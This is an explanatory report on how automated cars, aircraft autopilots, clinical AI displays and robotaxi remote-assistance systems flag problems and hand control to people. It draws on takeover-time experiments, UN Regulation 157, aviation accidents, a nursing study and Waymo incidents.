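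With three seconds of warning, drivers acted soonest but had less than a second left to avoid the hazard. A short takeover time can therefore indicate a bad design. People under pressure also tend to overreact, for example by wrenching the wheel.

Liang and colleagues describe the relation between warning time and outcome as an inverted U. Outcomes improve as the warning grows longer than the driver's takeover time, level off, and then slowly decline. The curve is a sketch rather than a fit to data, and there is stronger evidence for its short end, where several experiments show that very short warnings are harmful. For long warnings, Liang and colleagues mainly report that safety stops improving, while efficiency and comfort suffer. The effect on comfort varies, since older drivers in one study preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15.

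The main safety argument against a long warning is that drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. At 120 km/h, a car that requests a takeover 60 seconds before roadworks is still two kilometres away from them. The driver looks up and sees an empty road with clear markings, and nothing happens for the next few seconds. Because the roadworks are out of sight, the request looks the same as a false alarm. The driver may decide that the car made a mistake and go back to the phone, or take over and learn that requests are rarely urgent.

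This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The review credits the point to Huang and Pitts (2022), whose experiment compared budgets of only four and seven seconds. More direct evidence comes from a study of two-stage warnings, in which a first signal prompts the driver to get ready and a second calls for action. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that drivers did well with seven seconds between the signals but paid more attention to their other task with nine. The two-stage design also partly solves the problem, because an early notice that requires no action can't easily seem false, and the call for action can wait until the driver can see the reason for it.

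### Matching the warning to the driver

No fixed budget suits both an alert driver on an empty road and a tired one in traffic. Liang and colleagues therefore propose an *adaptive* budget, which the car calculates for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The *takeover buffer* is the time a driver has left, after beginning deliberate control, to brake, change lanes or simply settle. If the car predicts that a driver will need three seconds to begin deliberate control and the buffer is six, it should ask the driver to take over nine seconds before it reaches its limit. It can base this prediction on traffic density, sensors in the wheel and pedals, and a camera that tracks where the driver is looking. If the camera detects a phone in the driver's hand, that would justify more than a second of extra warning.

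People take longer to take over when they have more time, which complicates the formula. If drivers need three seconds with a seven-second budget, a designer who adds a six-second buffer will set the budget to nine. Drivers will then take slightly more than three seconds, leaving a buffer of slightly less than six. The prediction therefore has to assume the budget the car will actually give. The effect is limited, though. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, drivers took only about a second longer with a 15-second budget than with a three-second one.

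The size of the buffer is harder to settle. Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from the recommended time budgets in ten studies and found an average buffer of six seconds, more than twice the average takeover time. But researchers can recommend only budgets they tested, and five of the ten studies compared just two budgets and recommended the longer one. Six seconds may therefore be closer to a lower limit than to an optimum.

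#### The Delft experiment

Liang and colleagues studied the buffer directly by putting 57 people in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while participants did a memory task of varying difficulty, pressing a button when a blue box reappeared in an earlier position. After 30 to 60 seconds, the car beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!", seven seconds before it would have reached a crash in its lane. The driver had to steer round the crash and return to the right-hand lane. Each person did this nine times, with different combinations of traffic and memory task.

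Nobody crashed when given seven seconds to take over, but in denser traffic people braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. They also felt less satisfied and more at risk. A harder memory task had weaker effects and did not significantly change how hard they braked or how sharply they steered.

Drivers did best when they took over with a buffer of five to six seconds left. The researchers take this as a possible optimum, beyond which more time adds little, but their design can't establish that. Every request came seven seconds ahead, so a driver had to take over within one second to have a six-second buffer. Drivers with long buffers may have done well because they were quick and alert, or because their road was empty, rather than because of the buffer. No driver could have had an eight-second buffer, so the experiment can't show whether eight seconds is better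 or worse than six.

After each takeover, the participants stated how much more or less time they would have liked, and most wanted more than seven seconds. From these answers the researchers derived a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to predicted takeover times of up to three seconds and 5.30 seconds to longer ones. The rule gives some slower drivers less time than faster ones. A driver predicted to need 3.0 seconds gets 9.35, but one predicted to need 3.1 gets only 8.40. A working system would have to smooth out this drop.

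The rule matched people's stated wishes better than a fixed seven seconds did, with an average error 13% smaller. This was an easy test to pass, because the researchers built the rule from the same participants' answers. Most participants also wanted more than seven seconds, so a longer fixed budget would probably have done better too. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet driven with the rule, and they recommend it only for situations that leave the car time to choose when to request a takeover. The case for adaptive budgets therefore rests mainly on the well-established variation in takeover times, and much less on any trial of a car that adapts.

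### What the car can see coming

The car can give a long warning only if it detects the problem early enough. At 120 km/h, a ten-second warning requires detecting the problem 333 metres away. If the sensors first recognise an object at 200 metres, the car will reach it in six seconds. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would begin to act about 110 metres from the object. A motorway exit, however, is on the map, so the car can detect it five kilometres away, two and a half minutes ahead, and time its takeover request accordingly. Advance flagging therefore depends as much on whether a problem is foreseeable as on how well the system can recognise its own limits.

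At 60 km/h, the same 200 metres gives the driver twelve seconds instead of the six available at 120 km/h. The car can also slow down while it waits for the driver. If it brakes steadily from 120 km/h to stop just before the object, its average speed halves and the driver again has twelve seconds. This takes a deceleration of about 2.8 m/s², which is firm but far from an emergency stop. If the request was a false alarm, however, the car will have slowed unnecessarily on a motorway with other traffic behind it.

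A car that has to stop safely without the driver can't wait long before braking. At 120 km/h, it needs 139 metres to stop at a deceleration of 4 m/s², so if a hazard appears 200 metres ahead, the car has less than two seconds before it must brake. The average takeover time is longer than that, so the car has to start responding before most drivers do.

#### How UN Regulation 157 divides the work

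The regulation has separate rules for planned and unplanned events because of the same limit on foresight. The two groups differ in the information the car has in advance, not in how dangerous the events are. UNECE describes unplanned events as "assumed as very likely in happening". Besides road construction, the examples include bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a truck.

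In either case, the car cannot rely on the driver alone to prevent a collision. It has to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed it operates at. If avoiding a collision would require braking at 5 m/s² or more, the car has to carry out an emergency manoeuvre. The manufacturer also has to base the car's declared maximum speed on how far ahead it can reliably detect things, even after the sensors have aged, so a shorter detection range means a lower maximum speed.

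The regulation is stricter than the typical experiment, in which a crash blocks the lane and the driver has seven seconds to avoid it. An approved car would have to stop for that crash even if the driver didn't respond. The experiments are still useful for judging how well people steer after a request to take over, but a driver's failure in one does not show that an approved car would have hit something.

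UNECE also requires the car to help the driver during the handover. When the car signals the driver to take over, it must switch off any film or game on its built-in screens, though this does nothing about a phone in the driver's hand. It must also manage the wipers, lights and demisting so that the driver can see the road. If the driver doesn't respond, the fallback can include a lane change towards a hard shoulder, normally no sooner than three seconds after the fallback begins. Only a car that can make such a lane change may use the system above 60 km/h.

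The original 2021 regulation limited speed to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added the rules on lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. The regulation has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record, and the Council of the European Union listed it among those open to amendment in June 2026. At a meeting that month, countries approved the separate rules for fully automated driving. Parties to the underlying agreement have six months from July to object, according to a United Nations notice (2026), and an official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

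Few conditionally automated cars have reached buyers. Mercedes-Benz began selling one in Germany in 2022 and BMW in 2024, both at first for traffic of up to 60 km/h. Liang and colleagues note that Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds to respond. At 60 km/h a car travels 167 metres in that time, less than half the distance it would travel at 130 km/h, so the early systems could realistically give ten seconds' warning of many hazards that sensors can see.

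### Automation that hides the problem

All of this assumes that the car alerts the driver. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of how drivers behave when they regain control, lists silent failures among the factors that significantly influence takeover time. In the most dangerous kind, a system corrects for a growing disturbance without alerting anyone, then reaches the limit of what it can correct. Bainbridge warned about such hidden faults in 1983, and in 1985 one nearly destroyed an airliner.

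#### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The left engines pushed harder than the right, so the aircraft tended to swing and roll to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot had no control of the rudder, so it held the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further left.

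For a while this worked, and the flight seemed under control. The crew concentrated on the dead engine and the aircraft's falling speed. As the speed dropped, the autopilot had to apply more correction until it reached its limit, and the aircraft began to roll right anyway. The captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose by hand. This also removed the leftward correction, and the aircraft rolled over and dived into cloud. It fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. All 274 people on board survived, two of them with serious injuries.

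The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine, his failure to monitor the instruments and his over-reliance on the autopilot. The criticism is fair, because the instruments and the turned control wheel contained the information he needed. But the autopilot had also removed the most natural warning. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the aircraft pull to the right from the start, and would have had to push harder as the pull grew. The captain took over only when the autopilot could correct no further. The time he had to respond had been shrinking for minutes without his knowledge, and almost none was left when he took the controls.

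A car could do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose a tyre loses air slowly and pulls the car to the right. The lane-keeping system steers further and further left to keep the car in the centre of its lane. A monitor that checks only lane position would miss the problem, but one that checks how hard the system has to steer could warn the driver several kilometres before the system can no longer compensate. The warning would also prepare the driver for the pull they will feel when they take over.

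#### Air France 447

An obvious failure doesn't guarantee a good takeover either. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected at once, with an alarm, so no fault had been growing unnoticed. The aircraft was still flying normally, and the crew could have kept it level by holding its attitude and thrust steady until the readings recovered, which took about a minute.

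The pilot at the controls took over within seconds, an excellent takeover time, but he then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

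The China Airlines captain had no usable warning of how little control remained. The Air France crew had an unmistakable signal and, by motorway standards, a great deal of time, but they did not understand what had failed or what the aircraft was doing. More time helps people who use it to work this out, but the alarm did little to help this crew do so. Martens and Zhang similarly caution that their figures measure how soon people take over, not how well.

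## What a warning should tell the operator

The pilots of Air France 447 knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but they never understood what the aircraft was doing. A flag can carry more than the fact that something is wrong. The car approaching the roadworks could give its driver any of these:

| Content of the flag | Example | What the driver still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| A bare alarm | Three beeps | What is wrong, and what to do |
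| A likelihood | "Lane-keeping 70% likely to fail" | Why, and what to do |
| The reason for doubt | "Two sets of lane markings ahead" | Which set to follow |
| The underlying data | The camera picture, with the car's intended path drawn on it | Whether the path is right |
| A recommended action | "Follow the temporary markings" | Whether the advice is right |

A more detailed message can leave the driver less time to react. Ten words take two or three seconds to read, which is a large part of a seven-second warning, and the driver spends that time looking at a screen. An alarm with no message is quicker to take in, but the driver then has to search the road for the problem.

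A warning that recommends an action requires the least thought from the operator. But the system makes the recommendation when it is close to its limits and its advice is least reliable. For example, a car that warns the driver because it cannot identify the right lane markings cannot reliably recommend which ones to follow. The safest recommendations are therefore ones that suit many different faults, such as slowing down or taking the wheel.

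A likelihood has the advantage that the car can display it all the time. A driver who has watched the car's uncertainty grow may be better prepared to take over when asked.

### Drivers who can see the car's uncertainty

Several research groups have compared drivers who have such a display with drivers who don't. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed drivers a schematic face that looked uncertain when the situation was unclear. This increased the *time to collision*, the time the car would take to hit something if nothing changed. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) used seven bars on the instrument panel, one for each level of uncertainty. Drivers with the bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing other things, but took control of the car faster than drivers without them. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) summarise both experiments in *Automation Transparency*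 and report a more detailed one of their own.

Thirty-four people sat in a simulator of a car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while they did a visual search task on a tablet fixed to the centre console. Fog reduced visibility in steps from about a kilometre to 91 metres. One group had a stylised heartbeat on the instrument panel, which ran at 50 beats a minute in clear air and 140 in the thickest fog. The panel turned red for half a second whenever the rate rose.

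In the thickest fog, the car signaled the driver to take over seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle, while another vehicle was passing on the right. Both groups got this signal, so the experiment measured what the display added to an ordinary alarm.

| Average result | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
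| Time to first touch the controls | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

The difference in the last row wasn't statistically significant. Drivers with the display reacted about as quickly as those without it, but they steered more gently and kept further from a collision, probably because they were better prepared. The share of time they spent looking at the tablet fell by 22 percentage points between the 40 seconds of clear weather and the 40 seconds of thick fog that followed, just before the request. The other drivers did not significantly change where they looked, although they could see the fog through the windscreen.

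The researchers also froze the simulation partway through, blanked the screens and asked the drivers about the surrounding traffic. Those with the display answered more of these questions correctly. Their trust in the car rose and fell with the visibility, while the other group's did not.

The display also had drawbacks. Drivers who had it solved fewer search tasks, even in clear air. They reported more effort, though their answers to the other workload questions did not differ significantly. Just before the request, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat, and they particularly disliked having to keep checking it. Kunze and colleagues cite work by Large and colleagues (2017) in which people who monitored such displays for a long time missed changes. An uncertainty display can thus give the driver one more thing to watch, and attention to it can fade too.

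Designers have tried to make the information easier to notice. Kunze and colleagues suggest displays that drivers can see from the corner of the eye. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) evaluates three ways to guide drivers' gaze back to the road while they use a head-up display for something else. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) ran two online studies, with 280 and 238 people who watched videos of automated driving, and found that colour conveyed uncertainty best. Participants did not have to take over from the automation, so the studies did not test whether colour leads to safer driving.

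The takeover experiments are good evidence that drivers can use accurate information about uncertainty, but weaker evidence that a real car could provide it. In the heartbeat experiment, the researchers tied the display directly to the visibility and placed the only failure in the thickest fog. A real car would have to estimate its uncertainty, and the estimate would sometimes be wrong. If the car followed an old lane marking in clear air and estimated its uncertainty as low, the display would show a resting heart rate of 50. A driver who had learned to rely on the display would then have good reason to go back to the tablet.

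### A wrong prediction next to the right data

A study of nurses suggests that showing people the evidence too, so that they can judge for themselves, may not be enough to protect against an AI's confident errors. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe the experiment, which they published in *npj Digital Medicine*. In it, 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient.

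The researchers used four displays. All of them included a chart of the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). They differed in what the AI added:

- nothing
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations that highlighted relevant data
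- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone also helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, but the effects were weaker.

Participants followed the prediction even when the patient's data on the same screen contradicted it. Rayo thinks this was partly because the prediction was shown as a solid red bar, which in his words "swept everything else away".

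Participants and the algorithm could in principle have corrected each other, because the algorithm struggled with some cases that participants found easy on their own. But participants did much worse on those cases when the AI gave them a misleading prediction. Later analyses suggest that participants couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. The researchers found no sign that participants were trying less hard or had consciously left the decision to the AI. Shi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in people who checked language models' answers.

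The percentage on the screen was a prediction about the patient, not the algorithm's reliability, so the study didn't test whether nurses would respond well to a flag such as "few patients like this one in the training data". It does suggest that designers shouldn't put such a flag beside a large red bar.

#### What the percentages measure

Performance could drop by 120% because the researchers measured it using participants' ratings of concern, on a scale that Ohio State gives as 0 to 10. Participants did better the higher they rated emergencies and the lower they rated the other patients. A drop that large would be impossible if the researchers had counted the share of patients whom participants judged correctly. The percentages express the change in performance relative to working without AI.

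Neither Ohio State's account nor the essay by Morey and colleagues gives the exact formula, but there are two natural ways to get a figure above 100%. One is to measure performance by the gap between participants' average ratings of emergencies and of other patients. If those averages are 7 and 3 without AI, the gap is four points. A 50% improvement would widen it to six points, and a 100% decline would close it. A 120% decline would mean that participants worried slightly more about the patients who were fine than about the emergencies.

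"100% worse" could also mean twice as far from the ideal rating. An emergency rated at 7 is three points short of 10, so doubling that error would put the patient at 4. The misjudgement is serious on either reading, and it fits the researchers' report that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and the reverse, when the prediction misled them.

The percentages don't show how many patients would come to harm. Participants rated their concern but didn't treat anyone, and nearly all of them were students, although the analysis accounted for clinical experience. The figures also describe the best and worst predictions, not a typical shift. A hospital would need to know how often its algorithm makes such errors before it could tell whether nurses would do better with or without it.

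### Revealing an error the system hasn't detected

Morey and colleagues conclude from their work that a machine should convey to people how it is misaligned with the world, "even when it is unaware that it is misaligned to the world". By "misaligned" they mean that the machine's picture of the situation doesn't match reality.

A system can't report an error it hasn't detected, but it can show enough of how it interprets the situation for a person to find the error. Suppose a car displays its intended path on the windscreen, and the path leads straight into a row of cones. Even if every confidence score is high and the car raises no alarm, the driver can see that it has misread the road.

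The essay describes an imagined night nurse whose dashboard labels a patient "low risk" after missing a rise in heart rate over several hours. If the dashboard showed a chart of the heart rate next to the label, the nurse would see that something was wrong. With only the label, the nurse has nothing to compare it with and moves on to other patients.

Participants in the experiment already had a chart, so putting the raw data on the screen isn't enough if a prominent conclusion draws attention away from it. A designer could make the conclusion less conspicuous or show it only after the nurse has looked at the data. Highlighting the relevant data is riskier if the same AI chooses what to highlight, because an algorithm that overlooks a rising heart rate probably won't highlight it. A fixed rule that marks any steady trend would avoid this problem, but it would also mark many harmless trends.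 These remedies are plausible, but the experiment didn't compare them.

Displaying the system's intentions can also increase trust, whether or not the system deserves it. Colley and colleagues found that people trusted an automated car more when they could see its planned path. Drivers can check the car by comparing that path with the road, but if they only glance at the screen, a smooth line may just reassure them. Either way, the person has to look, so raw data is better suited to a nurse with a few minutes for each patient than to a driver with a few seconds.

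#### Testing people and AI together

A display can help in one case and do harm in another, so Morey and colleagues argue that developers should test people and AI together, a method they call *joint activity testing*. Testers measure how people perform on a range of difficult cases, including some where the AI does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it fails. They report the results for each group separately.

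Separate reporting matters because an average can hide failures. Suppose the AI improves performance by 60% in nine cases out of ten and worsens it by 110% in the tenth. If the cases count equally and people start from the same level in each, the average improvement is 43%. A hospital that saw only this figure would probably buy the system, even though nurses using it could badly misjudge one patient in ten.

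Morey and colleagues also warn against simply patching each fault that a test reveals, because no test covers every situation and a patch can introduce new faults. They would put more effort into helping people recognise and recover from failures that nobody anticipated. They say neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will do this well.

The researchers concede that joint testing is slow and expensive compared with automated tests of an algorithm, but call it the only reliable way at present to predict how people and AI will perform together. That is a strong claim to make about their own kind of method. Testers still have to think of the cases to include, so joint testing can show how people cope with a poor prediction but not how often the AI will make one. There is good support for the narrower point that testing an algorithm alone can miss how it affects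 people. In the nursing study, such a test could not have revealed that the algorithm's errors would make people fail at cases they otherwise found easy.

### Hazard lists drawn up before deployment

Long before anyone uses a system, engineers decide which warnings it can give. They list what could go wrong and use the list to guide which conditions the system checks. If they don't think of leftover lane markings, for example, the system won't have a warning for them.

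Some safety teams now ask language models to draft these lists. Siddique argues in *The Competence Shadow* (2026) that this can narrow what engineers look for. The "shadow" is what an AI-written list keeps people from considering, even if everything on the list is correct. Siddique's main example is a humanoid robot that cares for elderly people at home. An AI model trained on general robotics literature might list mechanical failures and collisions but overlook how a person with dementia might respond to the robot. An engineer who starts from that list may overlook those responses too.

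Siddique describes four mechanisms and assigns each a number for how much of the engineer's ability it leaves intact:

- The list influences what the engineer regards as a possible hazard (80%).
- The engineer spends most of the time checking entries instead of looking for missing ones (30%).
- The engineer doubts, and sometimes drops, a hazard that the AI didn't list (70%).
- Managers shorten the schedule because the AI produced a draft so quickly (60%).

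Siddique multiplies these to get about 10%. An engineer who would find 85% of all hazards working alone would therefore find fewer than 9% of those the AI missed. If the AI finds 65 of 100 hazards, the engineer finds only three of the other 35. Together they find 68, which is 17 fewer than the engineer would find without the AI.

The same model gives different results for other ways of working:

| Way of working | Hazards found, according to the model |
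|---|---|
| One engineer works without AI | 85% |
| AI drafts the list, and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
| An engineer does the analysis, and AI only handles formatting and paperwork | 84% |
| Three engineers and an AI work separately, and a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
| An engineer lists hazards first, and AI then looks for gaps | 90% |

#### How much of this is tested

Siddique states that the calculated figures in the table are illustrative, that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, and that controlled studies are the essential next step. The theorems' conclusions depend on assumptions that the theorems can't prove.

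Researchers have tested AI-written hazard lists. Siddique cites Diemert and Weber, who found useful information in 64% of a language model's responses. Qi and colleagues found that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that four leading models produced were valid. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 identified. These studies assessed the models' output but did not examine how reading it affected engineers' thinking.

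Evidence from other fields supports the idea that AI help can make people perform worse. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI help reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. In the nursing study, participants also became worse at cases they could handle alone. Neither study shows that an engineer loses nine-tenths of their ability to find what the AI missed.

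That figure is probably too pessimistic. It depends most on the 30% for attention, which assumes that an engineer with 30% of the time finds 30% as many hazards. People usually find the obvious hazards first, so the loss may be much smaller. The model also treats all hazards as equally easy to find, but those the AI misses may also be hard for engineers to find, which would lower the combined totals.

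#### Whether people should go first

Having people list hazards before they see the AI's list is a sensible remedy, because they can't anchor on a list they haven't seen and the AI can still contribute afterwards. But the AI may stay within the engineers' framing when it looks for gaps. Siddique allows for this by reducing the AI's contribution by 30%. A team could avoid much of the problem by having the AI write its own list separately and opening it only after the engineers have finished theirs.

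The modelled benefit depends on the engineers having enough time. Siddique writes that schedule pressure also affects the engineer's initial analysis, but the 90% figure excludes this effect. If managers cut the time by the same 40% as when AI goes first, the engineer finds 51 of the 100 hazards and the AI's suggestions add about 16. That total of 67 is no better than the 68 for reviewing an AI draft. Having the engineer go first therefore helps only if the organisation pays for a full human analysis, which is much of the cost it may have hoped to save by using AI.

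The ranking also depends on how good the AI is. If Siddique's other numbers stay the same, reviewing an AI draft becomes the better choice once the AI finds more than about 91% of hazards on its own. Current models may do better than those in the older tests, but a company would struggle to show that its AI had reached that level because, as Siddique points out, nobody can verify before deployment that a list of hazards is complete.

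## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for help

When a driverless taxi needs help, it sends a question to someone in an office, possibly on another continent. That person gives information or advice, and the car does the driving. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US robotaxi business, calls this *remote assistance*. It is close to a pure form of advance flagging, because the staff don't watch the cars and learn of a problem only if a car sends a request.

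### From the question to the answer

Waymo described the process in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), who had written to seven companies about their remote staff. A request goes like this:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question.
2. Waymo matches the question with a free agent who is certified for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at the situation and sends back a piece of information or advice.
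4. The car uses the advice or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to a common pool and takes the next request, which may come from any car.

Some questions are trivial, such as whether the car is clean. For harder ones, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. Waymo gives an example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Agents have to judge the scene from what the car transmits, and Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition.

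The car keeps making its own driving decisions while it waits for an agent to answer. Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. The cars also ask for help in some situations where they could confidently proceed. Many requests are therefore false alarms, which do little harm as long as agents are free to answer.

If the connection fails, the car is supposed to find a safe place to pull over. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its trucks do the same if nobody responds, for example by leaving the freeway. May Mobility, another company in the inquiry, lets its agents approve choices that fall outside the vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour. The vehicle proposes the choice before acting and still checks that it is safe.

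#### Seventy people and three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once. Half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that no other company in Senator Markey's inquiry used staff abroad.

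Much of the argument about overseas staff concerns delay. Waymo puts the median one-way transmission time at 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, and compares this to the blink of an eye. At 35 mph, a car travels about four metres in 250 milliseconds. But Waymo says the whole exchange, including the time the agent needs to look and respond, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If that means five seconds, the car covers almost 80 metres, and the agent's thinking time adds far more delay than the distance to Manila. Markey had also asked for the worst-case delay, but Waymo's answer gave only medians and averages.

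Remote assistance avoids long, uneventful watches because agents are always dealing with a specific question. But they have little time to form the picture of the situation that Bainbridge's operators needed, because they first see the street when the question arrives and usually move on within seconds. Agents can also get tired. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, day or night, with breaks away from their desks and a procedure for reporting fatigue.

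### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark along major streets. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car asked a remote agent for confirmation before crossing. So many cars did this at about the same time that a backlog formed, some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

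Cyprus Mail reported that videos showed robotaxis stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed the service a day later.

The figure of 7,000 crossings is little evidence of how well the system worked, because Waymo did not say how many cars got stuck or how long they waited. Even one car stopped in a junction can hold up all the traffic behind it.

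#### How the queue builds up

A service that works well on ordinary days can fail quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 50 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 100 a minute. If 800 cars each ask a question every ten minutes, the agents receive 80 a minute and can keep up. If a power outage then leads each car to ask every four minutes, the agents receive 200 a minute, twice what they can answer, and the queue at first grows by 100 a minute.

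The queue of questions for remote agents doesn't grow forever, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send new questions. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and its agents can answer 100 questions a minute. Each car stops until it gets its answer, then drives for four minutes before asking again. The queue stops growing when 400 cars are driving and the other 400 are stopped in the street, because 400 cars asking every four minutes send 100 questions a minute, which the agents can handle.

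| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Questions sent at first | 80 a minute | 200 a minute |
| Answers the agents can give | 100 a minute | 100 a minute |
| Cars standing still once the queue settles | About 40 | 400 |
| Time from question to answer | About 30 seconds | 4 minutes |

The example is harsher than Waymo's system, in which cars often resolve a question without an agent's answer. But it shows why a company can't plan its staffing from an average. If the cars ask for unrelated reasons, their questions spread out fairly evenly. With an average of 80 a minute, chance alone would push the number above 100 in roughly one minute out of a hundred, and it would almost never reach 200. After months of such data, a manager would conclude that 50 agents were enough. But a power cut gives every car in the area the same reason to ask, so the questions arrive together.

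Stanford CIS pointed out that some of the robotaxis in the jam were blocking others, so someone might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance treats each car independently, because an agent who takes the next question from the pool may tell a car it can go while another car is still blocking it.

#### Fewer questions or more people

Waymo said it introduced the confirmation checks early on out of caution and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Its remedy was a software update that alerts the cars to regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the example above, the agents could handle the load if each car sent a request every eight minutes instead of every four, which would help about as much as doubling the staff.

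The rule for deciding when to ask supports this up to a point, because the burden of a question includes the wait. A confirmation may be worth a half-minute wait at the kerb but not a four-minute wait in a junction. The rule would also support having the cars ask less readily whenever the queue is long, whatever the reason. But those checks were meant to catch mistakes, and reducing them during a power cut is risky. Waymo noted that police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions that day. The company published no figures on how often an agent's answer had prevented an error, so outsiders can't tell how many errors the fleet failed to prevent by asking less.

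Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw the power cut as a warning. "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem," he told reporters. He argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with one. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted federal rules for remote operations, including a requirement for backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both said companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

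Koopman's point is hard to answer with a software update about power cuts, because the update deals with only one shared cause, after it has happened. An earthquake could put out the lights, drop rubble in the road and damage the mobile network at once, and knowing that the power is off would answer only some of the cars' questions. Cummings's backup staff would help with the volume of requests, but only while the cars can reach them. If the network fails, the cars need a fallback that gets them out of the way on their own. Linking permits to fleet size also makes sense, because a company with 50 cars and five agents has the same kind of problem, but ten stranded cars won't paralyse a city.

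### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote agent can answer promptly and still be wrong. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, so drivers in both directions had to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes what followed.

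An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The drivers of five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped. There was no crash. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause.

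The car's advance flagging worked almost perfectly. It recognised that it might err, stopped, and asked the right question with plenty of time left, but the remote agent answered incorrectly. The NTSB does not say what the agent could see or why they gave that answer. The agent was working at one of Waymo's US centres, so moving all the work from the Philippines to the US would not have prevented the error.

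Waymo stresses that its cars can reject advice they assess as unsafe, but that safeguard is weak here. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors show a cyclist about to cross it. It has much less basis for rejecting an answer about whether the bus's signals are on, because that is what it requested help with. The car may check that the road ahead is clear, and it presumably was, but cars have to stop for the bus because a child might run out a moment later.

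The wrong "No" sent an empty car past a bus full of children, while a wrong "Yes" would only have kept it waiting a little longer. A designer could therefore demand more evidence for "No", for example by having a second agent confirm it. If each agent wrongly answers "No" in 2% of such cases and their errors are independent, both would do so in only 0.04%. But they would probably be looking at the same images, so glare that hides the lights from one agent would also hide them from the other. The car could also wait until the bus moves off or retracts its stop arms.

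#### A software fix for part of the problem

A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its fleet's software for a different fault involving school buses. Cars that had stopped for a bus set off again too soon, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Waymo's explanation, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), was that its software has features to keep the cars from holding up buses. A stopped car could drive on because its software determined that it was in the bus's way, without a wrong answer from a person.

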